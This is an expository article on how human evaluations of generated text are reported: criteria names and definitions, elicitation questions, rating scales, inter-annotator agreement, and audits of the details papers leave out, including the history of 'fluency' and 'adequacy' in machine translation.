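# Reporting human evaluations of generated text: criteria, questions, rating scales, evaluators and sample sizes

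## What a human evaluation is and what its write-up must let a reader do

A human evaluation is an experiment in which people judge a computer system's output, or use it while researchers measure their performance. It is a standard method in natural language generation (NLG), where computers produce text such as summaries, translations, dialogue turns and reports based on data. Automatic metrics, which typically score a text by its similarity to a human-written one, cost less and take less work. According to *Evaluating NLG systems* (van Miltenburg, 2023), researchers still generally treat human evaluation as the gold standard, because human readers ultimately have to appreciate the text. The published result is often an average score, whose meaning depends on how the researchers obtained it.

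The following write-up is invented:

> Three annotators rated 100 summaries from each of two systems for fluency and adequacy on a five-point scale. A scored 4.1 and B 3.8.

This looks like a win for A. But a reader cannot tell from it:

- what "fluency" and "adequacy" meant. Adequacy could be faithfulness to the source article, coverage of its main points, or usefulness to someone who has not read it;
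- what question the evaluators answered, and whether they had the source article in front of them;
- who the evaluators were: the authors, their students, professional editors, or strangers on a crowdsourcing platform (a website where people do short online tasks for pay);
- whether every evaluator rated every summary. If so, the scores rest on 1,200 ratings (three people, 200 summaries, two qualities). If each summary went to only one person, they rest on 400.

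The last point matters for more than sample size. Suppose A and B are equally good, but one of the three evaluators is strict and gives every summary a point less than the others would. If that evaluator happened to rate 20 of A's summaries and 50 of B's, A would finish 0.3 points ahead, the same gap as in the write-up. If all three evaluators had rated every summary, the strict one would have lowered both averages equally.

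Real reports can contain just as little detail. Belz and Thomson (2025) write in *HEDS 3.0*, the latest version of a standard form for recording human evaluations, that it is quite common for papers to give only the number of evaluators and the qualities they assessed before presenting tables of mean ratings. Readers cannot judge from such a report whether the evaluation was sound.

### The parts of an evaluation

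The systems are the natural place to start. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) advise authors to show example inputs and outputs, and to state whether "input" means the raw data or preprocessed data. In the invented case, a reader would want to know whether A and B summarised the same articles. If A had short news stories and B had court judgments, the 0.3 would partly reflect the difference in source texts.

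An item is one input with the outputs the systems produced for it. The 100 items are a sample from everything the systems could have summarised, so how they are chosen matters. A script can draw them at random, either from the whole set or within groups such as long and short articles. Researchers can also pick them by hand, which makes it easier to favour one system without meaning to.

The quality criterion is the aspect of quality being judged. It should be kept separate from the criterion name, the word a paper uses for it, because different papers can use the same word for different criteria. The criterion also determines what evaluators need to see. They can judge a summary's grammar from the summary alone, but they need the source article to judge its faithfulness. If evaluators rated adequacy without seeing the article, their ratings cannot measure faithfulness to it, even if the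 results table labels them that way.

Evaluators assess a criterion by answering an elicitation question and recording their answer on a rating instrument. One team might ask "How fluent is this text?", with 1 for "not at all fluent" and 5 for "very fluent". Another might present the statement "This text is fluent" and offer five degrees of agreement. Both teams could accurately report using "a five-point scale", even though their questions and labels differ. The instrument might also be a slider, a set of check-boxes or a yes/no choice. Its labels matter as much as its length, because a 4 that stands for "good" is a different answer from a 4 that stands for "minor errors only".

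The write-up should also report how many evaluators there were, how the researchers found them, what they knew about the subject, and what training they had. An author who recognises their own system's output may judge it differently from a stranger who does not know which system wrote each text.

Aggregation, the step from individual responses to the published score, can change the result. If one evaluator rates 80 summaries at an average of 4.5 and another rates 20 at an average of 3.0, pooling all 100 ratings gives 4.2, while averaging the two evaluators' averages gives 3.75. The invented write-up has a worse problem, because it names two qualities but gives each system only one number. If that number is the mean of the two, A could have 4.9 for fluency and 3.3 for adequacy, against 3.7 and 3.9 for B. A would then have the higher overall score, 4.1 to 3.8, although its summaries are less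 adequate.

The final part is the analysis, where the authors assess how strong a conclusion the result supports. The analysis includes the spread of the ratings, a test of whether a gap of 0.3 could easily arise by chance, and a measure of whether the evaluators agreed.

### Direct and relative judgement

In a direct judgement, an evaluator scores one output at a time. In a relative judgement, the evaluator sees outputs from two or more systems together and ranks them or picks the best. Belz and Thomson classify judgements by what evaluators see during each assessment, so a team that shows A's and B's summaries side by side is collecting relative judgements even if it asks for a score out of five. A reader can't tell from the invented write-up which kind was collected.

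Comparisons and direct scores support different conclusions. If evaluators preferred A's summary in 65 of 100 pairs, a reader learns that A tends to beat B, but both systems might be terrible. Direct scores can indicate a level of quality, provided that the points on the scale have labels. But they depend on each evaluator's own standard, whereas a strict and a lenient evaluator can still agree on which of two summaries is better. *SurveyWeave* (2026), a paper on software that writes literature surveys, used direct scores. Its raters looked at one survey at a time and saw nothing from any other system or from human writers, so that the scores would not be comparisons.

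Direct scoring was long the most common method. Howcroft and colleagues reviewed 165 NLG papers from 2000 to 2019 and found 478 separate assessments of a single criterion, of which 207 used direct scoring, 72 used relative judgement and 48 used agreement with a statement. The mix looks more even in recent work. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 on longer generated texts. They found yes/no judgements in 26%, pairwise comparisons in 22%, Likert scales (graded options, often degrees of agreement) in 22%, other numeric scales in 21% and rankings in 3%. The first survey counted assessments and the second counted papers, so the figures do not establish a trend.

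Some evaluations use no overall score. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, sees more studies in which knowledgeable people mark specific problems in a text, such as a false statement or an omission. He says this is because text from large language models is almost always fluent, and rating scales seem to work less well for the subtler faults that remain.

### Judging a text and measuring its use

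The evaluations described above collect people's opinions of a text. Researchers can instead give people a task to do using the text and measure their performance, such as how fast they find a piece of information or how often they reach the right decision. Researchers call judgements of the text by itself intrinsic evaluation, and measurements of its effect on something else, such as a person's work, extrinsic evaluation. Task measurements are much rarer than opinions, making up 35 of the 478 assessments that Howcroft and colleagues counted.

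The two are worth keeping apart because a text or system that does well on one can do badly on the other. Reiter describes a 2026 medical study by Bean and colleagues, who tested how well language models respond to health queries. The models did well when the researchers gave them the scenario directly and when another model played the user. They did much worse with human users, who often explained their situation in a confused way. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) cites an older study, by Belz and Gatt (2008), of referring expressions, the phrases that pick out one object among several. Belz and Gatt concluded that a system's ability to produce human-like phrases may have nothing to do with how well people perform with them. Their study tested automatic similarity scores rather than human ratings, so its evidence is indirect and weaker than the health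 study's.

In the invented write-up, nobody used the summaries for anything, so a score of 4.1 cannot support a claim that A's summaries help people work faster or decide better. Authors who do measure performance may have no rating scale to describe, but they need to tell readers what the task was and what they recorded.

### Agreement between evaluators

When several people rate the same outputs, researchers can check how far their responses match. This is inter-annotator agreement. A plain percentage of matches is easy to compute, but it flatters evaluators who nearly always give the same answer, since they will often match by luck. Krippendorff's alpha, a widely used measure, corrects for this:

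α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through a small case with two observers, Meg and Owen, who each give a 0 or a 1 to ten items. Sorted by the pair of responses they received, the ten items fall out like this:

| | Owen gave 0 | Owen gave 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Meg gave 0 | 5 items | 3 items |
| Meg gave 1 | 1 item | 1 item |

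Meg and Owen match on six items and differ on four, so the observed disagreement is 0.40. The expected disagreement is the chance that two responses drawn at random from all 20 will differ. With fourteen 0s and six 1s, that is (2 × 14 × 6) ÷ (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.442 = 0.095. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so their agreement is barely above chance even though they match 60% of the time. Nearly all their matches are shared 0s, which are likely by chance because 0 was the more common answer. If the 20 responses had split evenly between 0 and 1, the same six matches would have given an alpha of 0.24.

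Measuring agreement on a five-point scale also requires choosing whether a 1 against a 5 counts as a worse disagreement than a 4 against a 5. Krippendorff computes alpha several ways for one set of responses from four observers, on values from 1 to 5. Alpha is 0.743 when the values are treated as unrelated categories, 0.815 when they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 when they are treated as evenly spaced numbers. An alpha reported without its version is therefore hard to interpret or to compare with an alpha from another paper.

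Alpha also requires at least two responses per item, so items with only one are left out of the calculation. In *SurveyWeave*, three AI researchers completed 25 of 45 assigned ratings, and each survey received only one rating. *SurveyWeave* reports no agreement score and explains why, and it gives the exact question and rating scale. I would not call 25 single ratings strong evidence, but a reader can at least see that they cannot distinguish a good survey from a generous rater.

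Agreement can be low even when evaluators work carefully. Mei and colleagues point out that an agreement score can reflect both differences of taste and confusion caused by unclear instructions, and that it is less informative when the evaluators settled their differences by discussion. High agreement can also mislead, since evaluators may all misread the question in the same way.

### Interpreting, repeating and comparing

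Some readers of a write-up want to interpret the result, some want to repeat the experiment, and some want to compare the experiment with another. The details they need only partly overlap.

To interpret average ratings of 4.1 and 3.8, a reader needs to know what question the evaluators answered, how the scale was labelled, who the evaluators were, how many ratings went into each average and roughly how much those ratings varied. The reader can then judge whether the 0.3 difference is real and whether it matters. The layout of the web page the evaluators used will seldom change that judgment.

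For someone repeating the experiment, the layout may matter a lot. Van Miltenburg's standard is that others should be able to reproduce the work using only the paper. For that, they need the 200 summaries, the full instructions, the method of recruitment, any training, and the rules for discarding bad responses. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) lists five conditions for the measurement method alone: the name and definition of what the researchers measure, the evaluation mode (for instance, direct or relative), how they collect responses, how they process them, and any code they use. Even with a complete set of materials, a second team could copy the question "How adequate is this summary?" word for word, obtain the same scores, and still not know what the evaluators took "adequate" to mean.

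Comparing results across papers depends most on definitions. If another paper gives a system C an adequacy score of 3.9, a reader can place C between A and B only if they know that both teams measured the same quality, on similar texts, with similar evaluators and equivalent scales. Belz and Thomson warn that a shared criterion name does not establish that two papers measured the same quality. The reader needs these details from both papers, so one incomplete write-up is enough to prevent the comparison.

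### How common the method is now

LLM judges (large language models that score texts in place of people) have overtaken human evaluation as the most common alternative to automatic metrics. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,334 NLG papers from four conferences. The share with a human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025, while the share using LLM judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46%. Papers that used an LLM judge were somewhat more likely to include a human evaluation as well, so the judges have not simply replaced people, but only 16% of the 2025 papers compared the two.

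## What published papers leave out

Three teams have surveyed large sets of papers to count which details of human evaluations they report, and all three found large gaps. Howcroft and colleagues covered 165 papers from 2000 to 2019. Mei and colleagues coded 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 by hand. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025.

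The three teams' percentages are hard to compare directly because each team counted a different unit. Howcroft and colleagues count every assessment of a single criterion, so a paper whose evaluators rated fluency and adequacy counts twice. Mei and colleagues count papers, and look only at the first human evaluation in each. Kunilovskaya and colleagues count annotation tasks, each of which is one set of instructions that people applied to one set of data. Their 2,667 tasks include work other than judging systems, such as labelling news articles to build a dataset.

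### Missing definitions and questions

Howcroft and colleagues started with all 578 papers from the main specialist venues for NLG, a conference and a European workshop that later merged. They found 217 that seemed to contain a human evaluation and confirmed that 165 did. For each of those 165, they recorded 16 attributes, including the name and definition of each criterion as printed, the question evaluators answered and the type of rating instrument.

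These papers report 478 single-criterion evaluations. They omit the question put to evaluators for 311 of them (65%), the definition of the criterion for 279 (58%) and the criterion's name for 98 (21%). A paper with five undefined criteria counts five times in the 279. Just over half of the papers define none of their criteria.

Papers usually made the rating scale clear, including its size and labels, but a scale is of limited use to a reader who does not know the question. For 15 of the evaluations, from five papers, the team could not work out how evaluators had responded.

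Nine of the authors did the coding, and even in the final round a paper took 25 to 30 minutes on average. They knew the field and used a form they had designed and revised themselves. They probably spent some of that time deciding what a vaguely described criterion meant, but a reviewer who wants to understand the evaluation has to do that too.

More recently, Mei and colleagues found that 98% of papers state what evaluators judged. Their coders counted any stated aspect, including plain preference for one text over another, so the higher figure does not show how much the naming of criteria has improved. Mei and colleagues did not count definitions separately. The closest item on their list is whether a paper includes any guidelines for the evaluators, and 52% did.

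### Seven details out of twenty

Mei and colleagues drew up their list of 20 details from the literature on reproducible science. Five people then answered yes or no for each detail in each paper.

| Detail | Share of papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Criteria that evaluators judged | 98% |
| Number of items | 85% |
| Number of evaluators | 77% |
| Anything about the evaluators' background | 71% |
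| Reason for choosing the criteria | 52% |
| Task guidelines | 52% |
| Agreement score | 46% |
| Recruitment platform | 35% |
| Method for settling disagreements | 30% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Code or image of the rating interface | 28% |
| Earlier work cited in support of the criteria | 26% |
| Procedure for ensuring good ratings | 22% |
| Limitations of the evaluation | 18% |
| Number of items behind the agreement score | 17% |
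| Rules on who could take part | 14% |
| Ethics review | 11% |
| Standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 10% |
| Removal of poor responses | 6% |
| Power analysis | 0% |

The median paper reported 7 of the 20 items, and only five papers reported more than 13. No paper could have reported all 20, because one of them is a power analysis (a calculation of how many ratings a study needs to detect a difference of a given size), and no paper had used one.

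A paper need not report all twenty details, because some overlap and others do not apply to every study. Evaluators who settle every disagreement by discussion, for example, may have no agreement score to report. Mei and colleagues expect most studies to be able to report about 15 or 16, and the median paper reports a little under half of that.

The true gaps are probably larger, because the coding was lenient. A paper earned credit for any information about a detail, even if it was too little to be useful. "The evaluators were students" would count as background information. *The Iron(ic) Melting Pot* (Loakman, Maladry and Lin, 2023), a survey of humour, irony and sarcasm generation, describes a paper that would presumably earn credit too. That paper reproduced the information sheet it gave to participants, but the sheet described them as living in "(country)", with the country's name removed.

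The coding may somewhat exaggerate how often papers leave out the recruitment platform and payment, because the coders had a single answer for "no" and "not applicable". A paper whose authors rated the outputs themselves could be marked as omitting both details, even though there was no platform or payment to report. This is less likely to have affected the rates for guidelines and measures of spread, since nearly every evaluation has instructions and nearly every set of ratings has a spread.

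Readers also often need the appendix to find the details of the human evaluation. In 20% of the papers the details were only there, and another 47% split them between the appendix and the main text.

Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting in papers that use human ratings to check an LLM judge, even though any error in those ratings carries over into the assessment of the judge.

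### Evaluations compared with dataset creation

Kunilovskaya and colleagues can compare evaluations with other uses of human judgement, because they recorded the purpose of each task. Their model filled in 26 categories for every task, and from these they calculated a score for completeness of reporting:

score = details reported ÷ details applicable

Ten details apply to every task, including the evaluators' recruitment source, training, language proficiency and pay, and the numbers of evaluators and items. Screening applies only when the evaluators are crowdworkers. Age, gender, nationality, country of residence and political orientation apply only to tasks on subjective or social language, such as judging hate speech.

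Suppose that 12 details apply to a task and the paper reports six. The six it omits include the agreement measure and the method for settling disagreements. The score is 6/12, or 0.50. If only one person had rated each text, those two details would no longer apply, and the same description would score 6/10, or 0.60. A study with a weaker design can therefore get a higher score. The score also weights every detail equally and has no separate entry for the definition of a criterion or the elicitation question, which were the most common omissions in the older audit.

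Within those limits, dataset-creation tasks scored substantially higher than evaluations of model output throughout 2018 to 2025, even though scores rose overall. Papers were more likely to leave out recruitment, pay, training and quality control for evaluations.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues also fitted a regression to predict whether a paper mentions at least one of four safeguards for a task: training, removal of poor responses, an agreement measure, or a way of settling disagreements. Mentioning a safeguard was strongly and positively associated with dataset creation (p < 0.001), but only weakly associated with publication year after controlling for purpose.

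The audit does not establish why. In a dataset paper the labels are the main contribution, so authors and reviewers have reason to care how people made them. In a paper about a new system, the human evaluation may be one paragraph near the end. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also raise the possibility that authors who rate outputs themselves often do not mention it.

About half of the purposes they recorded were evaluations of model output, so their overall reporting rates overstate how well papers report human evaluations.

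### Why the audits give different rates

The largest apparent contradiction concerns recruitment. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found recruitment information for 90.4% of tasks, while 65% of the papers that Mei and colleagues read named no recruitment platform. But Kunilovskaya and colleagues counted any description of where the evaluators came from, such as "three PhD students" or "the authors", whereas Mei and colleagues looked for the name of a platform. Only 834 of the 2,667 tasks in the first audit used crowdsourcing alone. If only those tasks were counted, the 90% would fall to 31%, close to the 35% of papers that named a platform in the second audit.

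The 86.5% rate that Kunilovskaya and colleagues give for reporting evaluators' expertise also needs care, because it includes 1,061 tasks that the model classed as needing no special knowledge. For those tasks, the paper may not mention expertise at all. Among the remaining 1,606 tasks, 78% came with a description of the evaluators' expertise.

Going by the counts in the same audit, pay was reported for 56% of tasks, compared with 29% of papers in the audit by Mei and colleagues. Part of the difference again comes from a coding rule. The model was told to record work as unpaid whenever authors did it themselves, and unpaid work counts as reported. Without the unpaid tasks, the rate is 42%. Some of the remaining difference is probably because the sample includes dataset creation.

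The difference is reversed for guidelines, which Kunilovskaya and colleagues found for 34% of tasks and Mei and colleagues found in 52% of papers. Kunilovskaya and colleagues were stricter here, counting only guidelines that a reader could obtain and use to repeat the task, whereas Mei and colleagues accepted a description of the task and its instructions. The two teams used nearly the same criterion for the number of items and got similar results, with 86% of tasks and 85% of papers reporting it.

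### Earlier surveys and creative text

*Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019) examined 89 papers from two conferences in 2018 and found one or more statistical analyses of the human ratings in 33%. The later figure from Mei and colleagues is 10%, but this does not show a decline, because the two surveys counted different things. The 2019 survey counted significance tests, such as a t-test, while Mei and colleagues counted measures of spread or uncertainty, and a paper can easily have one without the other.

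Other comparisons with 2018 suggest improvement. Van der Lee and colleagues found that 55% of papers reported the number of evaluators and 12.5% reported an agreement score. In the recent audit, those figures were 77% and 46%. The two teams asked much the same questions about these details, so some of the rise is probably real, although the later sample covers only longer texts. The share of papers reporting demographic information rose from 18% to 71%, but lenient coding could explain much of that increase. A 2021 journal article, *Human evaluation of automatically generated text*, still described little agreement on how researchers should evaluate text generation systems.

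The same gaps appear in work on creative text, where the identity of the evaluators arguably matters more, since whether a joke is funny depends on who reads it. Of the 17 papers with human evaluations that Loakman and colleagues reviewed, only seven gave any demographic information about the evaluators, and none gave their age or gender. Twelve described recruitment, nine mentioned agreement between evaluators, five said how much they were paid and four described training.

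*Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems* (Hämäläinen and Alnajjar, 2021) reviewed 23 papers, 12 from a conference on computational creativity and 11 from one on NLG, to see why researchers chose their criteria. Fifteen gave no reason. Two others took their questions from a 2012 study of generated poetry, which had not explained the choice either. One paper reported percentages without explaining how the evaluators had produced them.

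These samples are small, so a few papers more or less would change the percentages noticeably. But they make it unlikely that the gaps are limited to one type of text or one research community.

### Errors in the audits

How the teams found their papers could have affected the rates. Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for 34 terms such as "human evaluation" and "annotator". Authors who mention evaluators in the abstract may well describe them more fully in the paper, and the team accepts that its rates could be optimistic for this reason.

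To check, they drew a random sample of 3,000 papers from the same venues and years, of which 1,085 contained human annotation. Where frequencies differed significantly between the two samples, the average difference was 5.2 percentage points, with no consistent direction, and the largest differences were 16 points one way and 18 the other. Small differences between rates in this audit therefore mean little, and an occasional rate could be quite inaccurate.

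Mei and colleagues were less likely to miss papers because of their keywords, which matched 92% of all papers. To find papers with human evaluations of long texts, they relied on a majority vote of three language models. They then removed 72 of the 356 papers in their sample after hand coding showed that these did not belong. Wrongly rejected papers are harder to recover. Among 50 papers that the models had rejected for lacking a human evaluation, three did contain one. If the models tended to miss evaluations with very short descriptions, reporting is better in the final sample than in the literature as a whole.

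Using a language model to extract details from papers adds errors. Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested the model they used, Gemini-3.1-Pro, on 72 tasks from 41 papers. At least two people had coded each task and then settled their differences. The model matched the settled answers 79.9% of the time (Krippendorff's alpha 0.61), while two people coding independently matched each other 79.2% of the time (alpha 0.59).

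The model did well, but the test was probably easier than the real job. The team had dropped 20 of its original 61 papers, either because the coders could not settle how many tasks a paper contained or because it had more than three difficult tasks. The 1,603 papers presumably still include some like these.

The model also matched the settled answers least often on the three details with the highest reporting rates, at 59% for recruitment, 58% for the number of items and 53% for expertise. But the reporting rates don't require an exact match. If the model records "crowdsourcing" where the right answer is "mixed", the source is wrong, but the paper is still correctly counted as giving one.

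The label for a task's purpose did better, at 80%. The comparison between evaluations and datasets depends on this label, but random mistakes in it would make the difference between the two groups look smaller, so they are unlikely to have created it.

Mei and colleagues got worse results with a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini. It agreed with the human coders only half the time on the yes/no question of whether a paper included guidelines. They used its answers only for questions where it reached 75% accuracy, and kept the hand-coded papers as their main evidence.

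The human coders disagreed with each other too. On five test papers, three of the coders for Mei and colleagues matched the lead authors' answers on 81% of the yes/no questions. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance as alpha does but compares only two evaluators at a time, was 0.51. However, the paper's sample paragraph, which uses this same study to show other authors how to report an evaluation briefly, gives the figures as 73% and 0.54.

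Howcroft and colleagues published agreement scores for seven of their attributes. Among the five coders who agreed best, alpha was 0.64 for the type of rating instrument but only 0.25 for the criterion. The counts of missing definitions and questions have no published measure of reliability.

Some of this disagreement comes from incomplete descriptions in the papers. In the audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, two people reading the same paper agreed 99% of the time on whether it reported the evaluators' age, and 96% of the time on the rate of pay. They agreed only 52% of the time on the evaluators' level of expertise, which they often had to infer.

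## One word for several qualities: how fluency, adequacy and other rating categories are used

Readers may not be able to tell what quality a paper's evaluators judged, even when the paper names it. "Fluency" and "adequacy" had fairly exact meanings when machine translation researchers adopted them in the early 1990s. Papers now use both words for various qualities, and use other words for their original meanings.

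### The original definitions

The US Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) funded three machine translation projects in the early 1990s and wanted to measure their progress. In 1992, panels of professional translators graded the output on a scale modelled on one the US government used for human translators. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) reports that it was hard to get enough experts for a week or more, and hard to get them to agree. ARPA's evaluation team therefore replaced the panels with two narrower judgements that any literate English speaker could make.

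For adequacy, the organisers split a professional translation of the source text into fragments, usually shorter than a sentence, and evaluators rated from 1 to 5 how much of each fragment's information they could find in the machine's output. For fluency, the same people rated whether each sentence of the output read like good English. They did this without the professional translation, so a well-written sentence could score highly even if it was wrong.

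Thirty people evaluated the translations in January 1994. They received written and spoken instructions with examples and worked through a practice text for each of the two tasks, which was more guidance than many later evaluators had. They produced 6,744 fluency ratings and 13,316 adequacy ratings. Among the systems translating from French, XLT scored highest on both measures, while Winger scored lowest for fluency and French Assistant scored lowest for adequacy.

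Even this definition of fluency had two parts, because evaluators had to decide whether each sentence was "well-formed and fluent in context". A sentence can be well-formed without following on from the one before it.

The Linguistic Data Consortium, an organisation that supplies language data to researchers, later wrote labels for both scales. Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007), in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, describe them as the most widely used method of judging translations by hand:

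| Score | Adequacy: how much of the reference translation's meaning the output expresses | Fluency, for output in English |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | All | Flawless English |
| 4 | Most | Good English |
| 3 | Much | Non-native English |
| 2 | Little | Disfluent English |
| 1 | None | Incomprehensible |

The labels on the fluency scale describe different qualities. "Flawless" is about errors, "non-native" is about who might have written the text, and "incomprehensible" is about whether anyone can understand it. An evaluator cannot tell from these labels how to rate a sentence that has six small mistakes but is easy to understand.

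### Whether evaluators kept the two apart

*Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages* (Koehn and Monz, 2006) used these scales to compare systems from 14 teams. The evaluators, mostly members of those teams, saw five translations of a sentence on one screen and rated each for adequacy and fluency, guided only by the labels. Their standards differed a lot. One evaluator's fluency ratings averaged 2.33 and another's 3.67, while average adequacy ratings ranged from 2.56 to 4.13.

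Almost all of the evaluators said they had trouble keeping to a consistent standard. A few wanted to split adequacy into two questions, one on whether the translation covered all the source words and one on whether it had the same meaning, including connotations. The answers can differ because a word-for-word translation of an idiom covers every word but loses the meaning.

In a test of the scales at the next year's contest, Callison-Burch and colleagues found that two evaluators gave a translation the same fluency score 40% of the time and the same adequacy score 38% of the time. Choosing at random among five labels would give 20%. Kappa was 0.25 for fluency and 0.23 for adequacy. Evaluators were also not very consistent with their own earlier scores. When they rated the same translation again, they repeated their fluency score 63% of the time and their adequacy score 57% of the time.

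Callison-Burch and colleagues also concluded that people have a hard time separating fluency from adequacy. Scores for the two were highly correlated, which they took as a sign that the distinction might be false. They recommended replacing both scales with ranking, where kappa was 0.37. But ranking only avoided the problem of definition, because evaluators ordered the translations from best to worst without being told which quality to judge.

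The correlation between fluency and adequacy scores is weaker evidence than it looks that evaluators confused the two qualities. Good translation systems tend to produce output that is both accurate and readable, so the scores would correlate even if every evaluator judged the qualities separately. Other figures from the same contest suggest that the scores were not interchangeable. For translations out of English, BLEU, an automatic score based on word overlap with a reference translation, had an average correlation of 0.66 with adequacy and 0.45 with fluency. These figures would match if the two human scores had ranked the systems identically. However, there were few systems per language pair, so a couple of swapped places in the rankings could explain much of the gap.

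The set-up had also changed since 1994. Evaluators in 2007 saw the source sentence and the reference translation while they scored fluency, so they could hardly avoid noticing mistranslations. Koehn and Monz mention another translation contest whose organisers collected the fluency ratings first, with the source sentence hidden. The evidence from 2006 and 2007 therefore counts against rating fluency and adequacy together with minimal instructions, but it does not show that evaluators would fail to separate them under the original procedure.

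### Adequacy outside translation

The original adequacy question assumes that the output should convey the entire meaning of another text, which is true of translations but not of most other generated text.

Even the best possible 50-word summary of a 1,000-word article about a museum expresses only a little of the article's meaning, which is a 2 on the consortium's scale. An evaluator who wants to give it a 5 has to reinterpret adequacy, perhaps as coverage of the main points. Suppose a visitor asks a chatbot whether the museum is open on Monday, and it replies, "No, but it opens at ten on Tuesday." The reply is not supposed to preserve the meaning of the question, so "adequate" can only mean something like suitable or helpful. For a text generated from a table of visitor numbers, "adequate" could mean that the text includes every figure in the table, or that the figures it includes are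 correct.

The meaning of "adequacy" also varies within translation. Pangeanic's *MTET Evaluator Manual*, an undated guide from a translation company, uses "accuracy" for preserving the meaning of the original and "adequacy" for the proper use of terms agreed with the client. An evaluator trained on this manual and one trained on the consortium's scale could both score the same translation for adequacy but judge different qualities.

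Nobody seems to have published a count of how many meanings adequacy has. Howcroft and colleagues list the meanings they found for ten common criterion names, but adequacy is not among them. Their full dataset is public, so a reader could look up adequacy there.

Yang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They used language models to sort criterion names from recent papers into standard categories. For human evaluations, the models put "adequacy" under relevance to the input, alongside "relevance", and "meaning preservation" under consistency with the input. In the 1994 evaluation, both "adequacy" and "meaning preservation" would have described the same quality. The models were given only the names, so the result shows how "adequacy" reads without a definition. Some of the papers whose "adequacy" criterion was sorted under relevance may well have used the older meaning.

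### From 204 names to 71 criteria

Howcroft and colleagues wanted to count what evaluators had judged as well as what papers called it. They worked in four steps:

1. For each evaluation, a coder copied out the criterion's name, definition and elicitation question, if the paper gave them.
2. The coder then wrote a paraphrase of what the evaluators had probably judged, using everything else in the paper. If the question was missing, the coder wrote a likely version of that too.
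3. The team grouped evaluations with similar definitions and questions. They did not use the papers' own criterion names for this step.
4. They gave each group a standard name and definition, which they call a normalised criterion. Coders could assign several of these to one evaluation if its criterion covered several qualities.

The normalised criteria form a tree. The first branches separate correctness, other kinds of goodness, and features that a text can have more or less of, such as humour. The next branches depend on whether evaluators judge the text alone, against its input, or against something else, such as the facts. Further branches separate form from content.

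The 478 evaluations used 204 different names, which the team reduced to 71 normalised criteria. Since 98 of the evaluations had no name, the 204 names presumably had about 380 uses, an average of fewer than two each. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, infer that about two thirds of the names did not reflect any real difference in what people judged.

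Some names covered a surprising range:

| Name used in papers | Different mappings | Some of the things evaluators had judged |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 15 | Grammaticality; readability; whether a human could have written it |
| Readability | 10 | Fluency; usefulness for a task; coherence and fluency together |
| Coherence | 8 | Order of the content; suitability of the content; fluency and grammaticality together |
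| Naturalness | 6 | Clarity; whether a human could have written it |
| Clarity | 4 | Understandability; correctness of the content relative to the input |
| Accuracy | 4 | Correctness relative to the input; whether readers can tell what a phrase refers to |

The 15 mappings for fluency are seven single criteria and eight combinations, but one combination appears twice in the list, so only 14 differ as printed. Howcroft and colleagues use "fluency" as the name of a normalised criterion, meaning that a text flows well and is not a string of unconnected parts. This criterion came up only 17 times, ranking joint seventh, although "fluency" was one of the most common names in the papers. Grammaticality came up 39 times.

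Conversely, papers used "correctness", "accuracy", "informativeness" and "clarity" at least once each for the same normalised criterion, the correctness of a text's content relative to its input. A search for papers on accuracy would miss evaluations of the same quality under the other three names. One sample question for this criterion, "is all the meaning of the input preserved?", is close to what adequacy meant in 1994.

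### Three papers that report fluency

Belz and colleagues compare three papers from 2020 that all report a criterion called fluency. The closest thing to a definition in each is:

- Yu and colleagues: "judging the question fluency";
- Van de Cruys: "grammatical and syntactically well-formed";
- Pan and colleagues: "follows the grammar and accords with the correct logic".

"The museum closed in 1990 because it first opened in 2005" is grammatical but makes no sense, so it should score well under the second definition and badly under the third. "The museum that the council that the voters elected funded closed" is both grammatical and logical, so it should score well under both. But most people would have to read it twice, so it should score badly if fluency means that a text flows.

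The first definition only repeats the word, so it does not help with either sentence. Belz and colleagues classify the first paper as having evaluated fluency, but add that they cannot really tell and that seeing the question put to evaluators might change their minds. They classify the second as having evaluated grammaticality and the third as having evaluated grammaticality plus coherence, so on their reading no two of the papers assessed the same thing.

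This is stronger evidence than the count of 15 because readers can compare the wording themselves. It shows that the problem exists, but a selection of three papers can't show how common it is.

### Questions that ask about two things

Another problem with the third definition is that raters must give one score for two qualities. Howcroft and colleagues found 50 elicitation questions with this problem. Most combined two criteria, and none combined more than four. An example of this type is "how grammatical and readable is this text?"

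Fifty is about 10% of all 478 evaluations. But papers printed the question for only 167 of them. If all 50 came from those, the share would be 30%. Howcroft and colleagues do not say whether they included questions their coders reconstructed, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

The answers are hard to use because evaluators who agree about a text can still score it differently. Suppose three evaluators all think a text deserves 5 for grammar and 1 for readability, but have to give it a single score. One averages the two and gives it a 3. Another thinks an unreadable text is a failure whatever its grammar, and gives it a 1. The third cares mostly about grammar and gives it a 4.

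The average of those scores is 2.7, which could also come from a text that all three evaluators found mediocre in both respects. If a new version of the system raises the average to 3.5, the authors cannot tell whether its grammar or its readability improved, or whether this time they happened to recruit people who care more about grammar. Collecting more ratings does not help, because each evaluator combines the two qualities into one number. The exception is a score at the top of the scale, since a text that everyone rates 5 is presumably both grammatical and readable.

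Asking two separate questions avoids the problem. Authors who want a single score can still average the answers, and readers can see what went into it.

### How far to trust the count of 15

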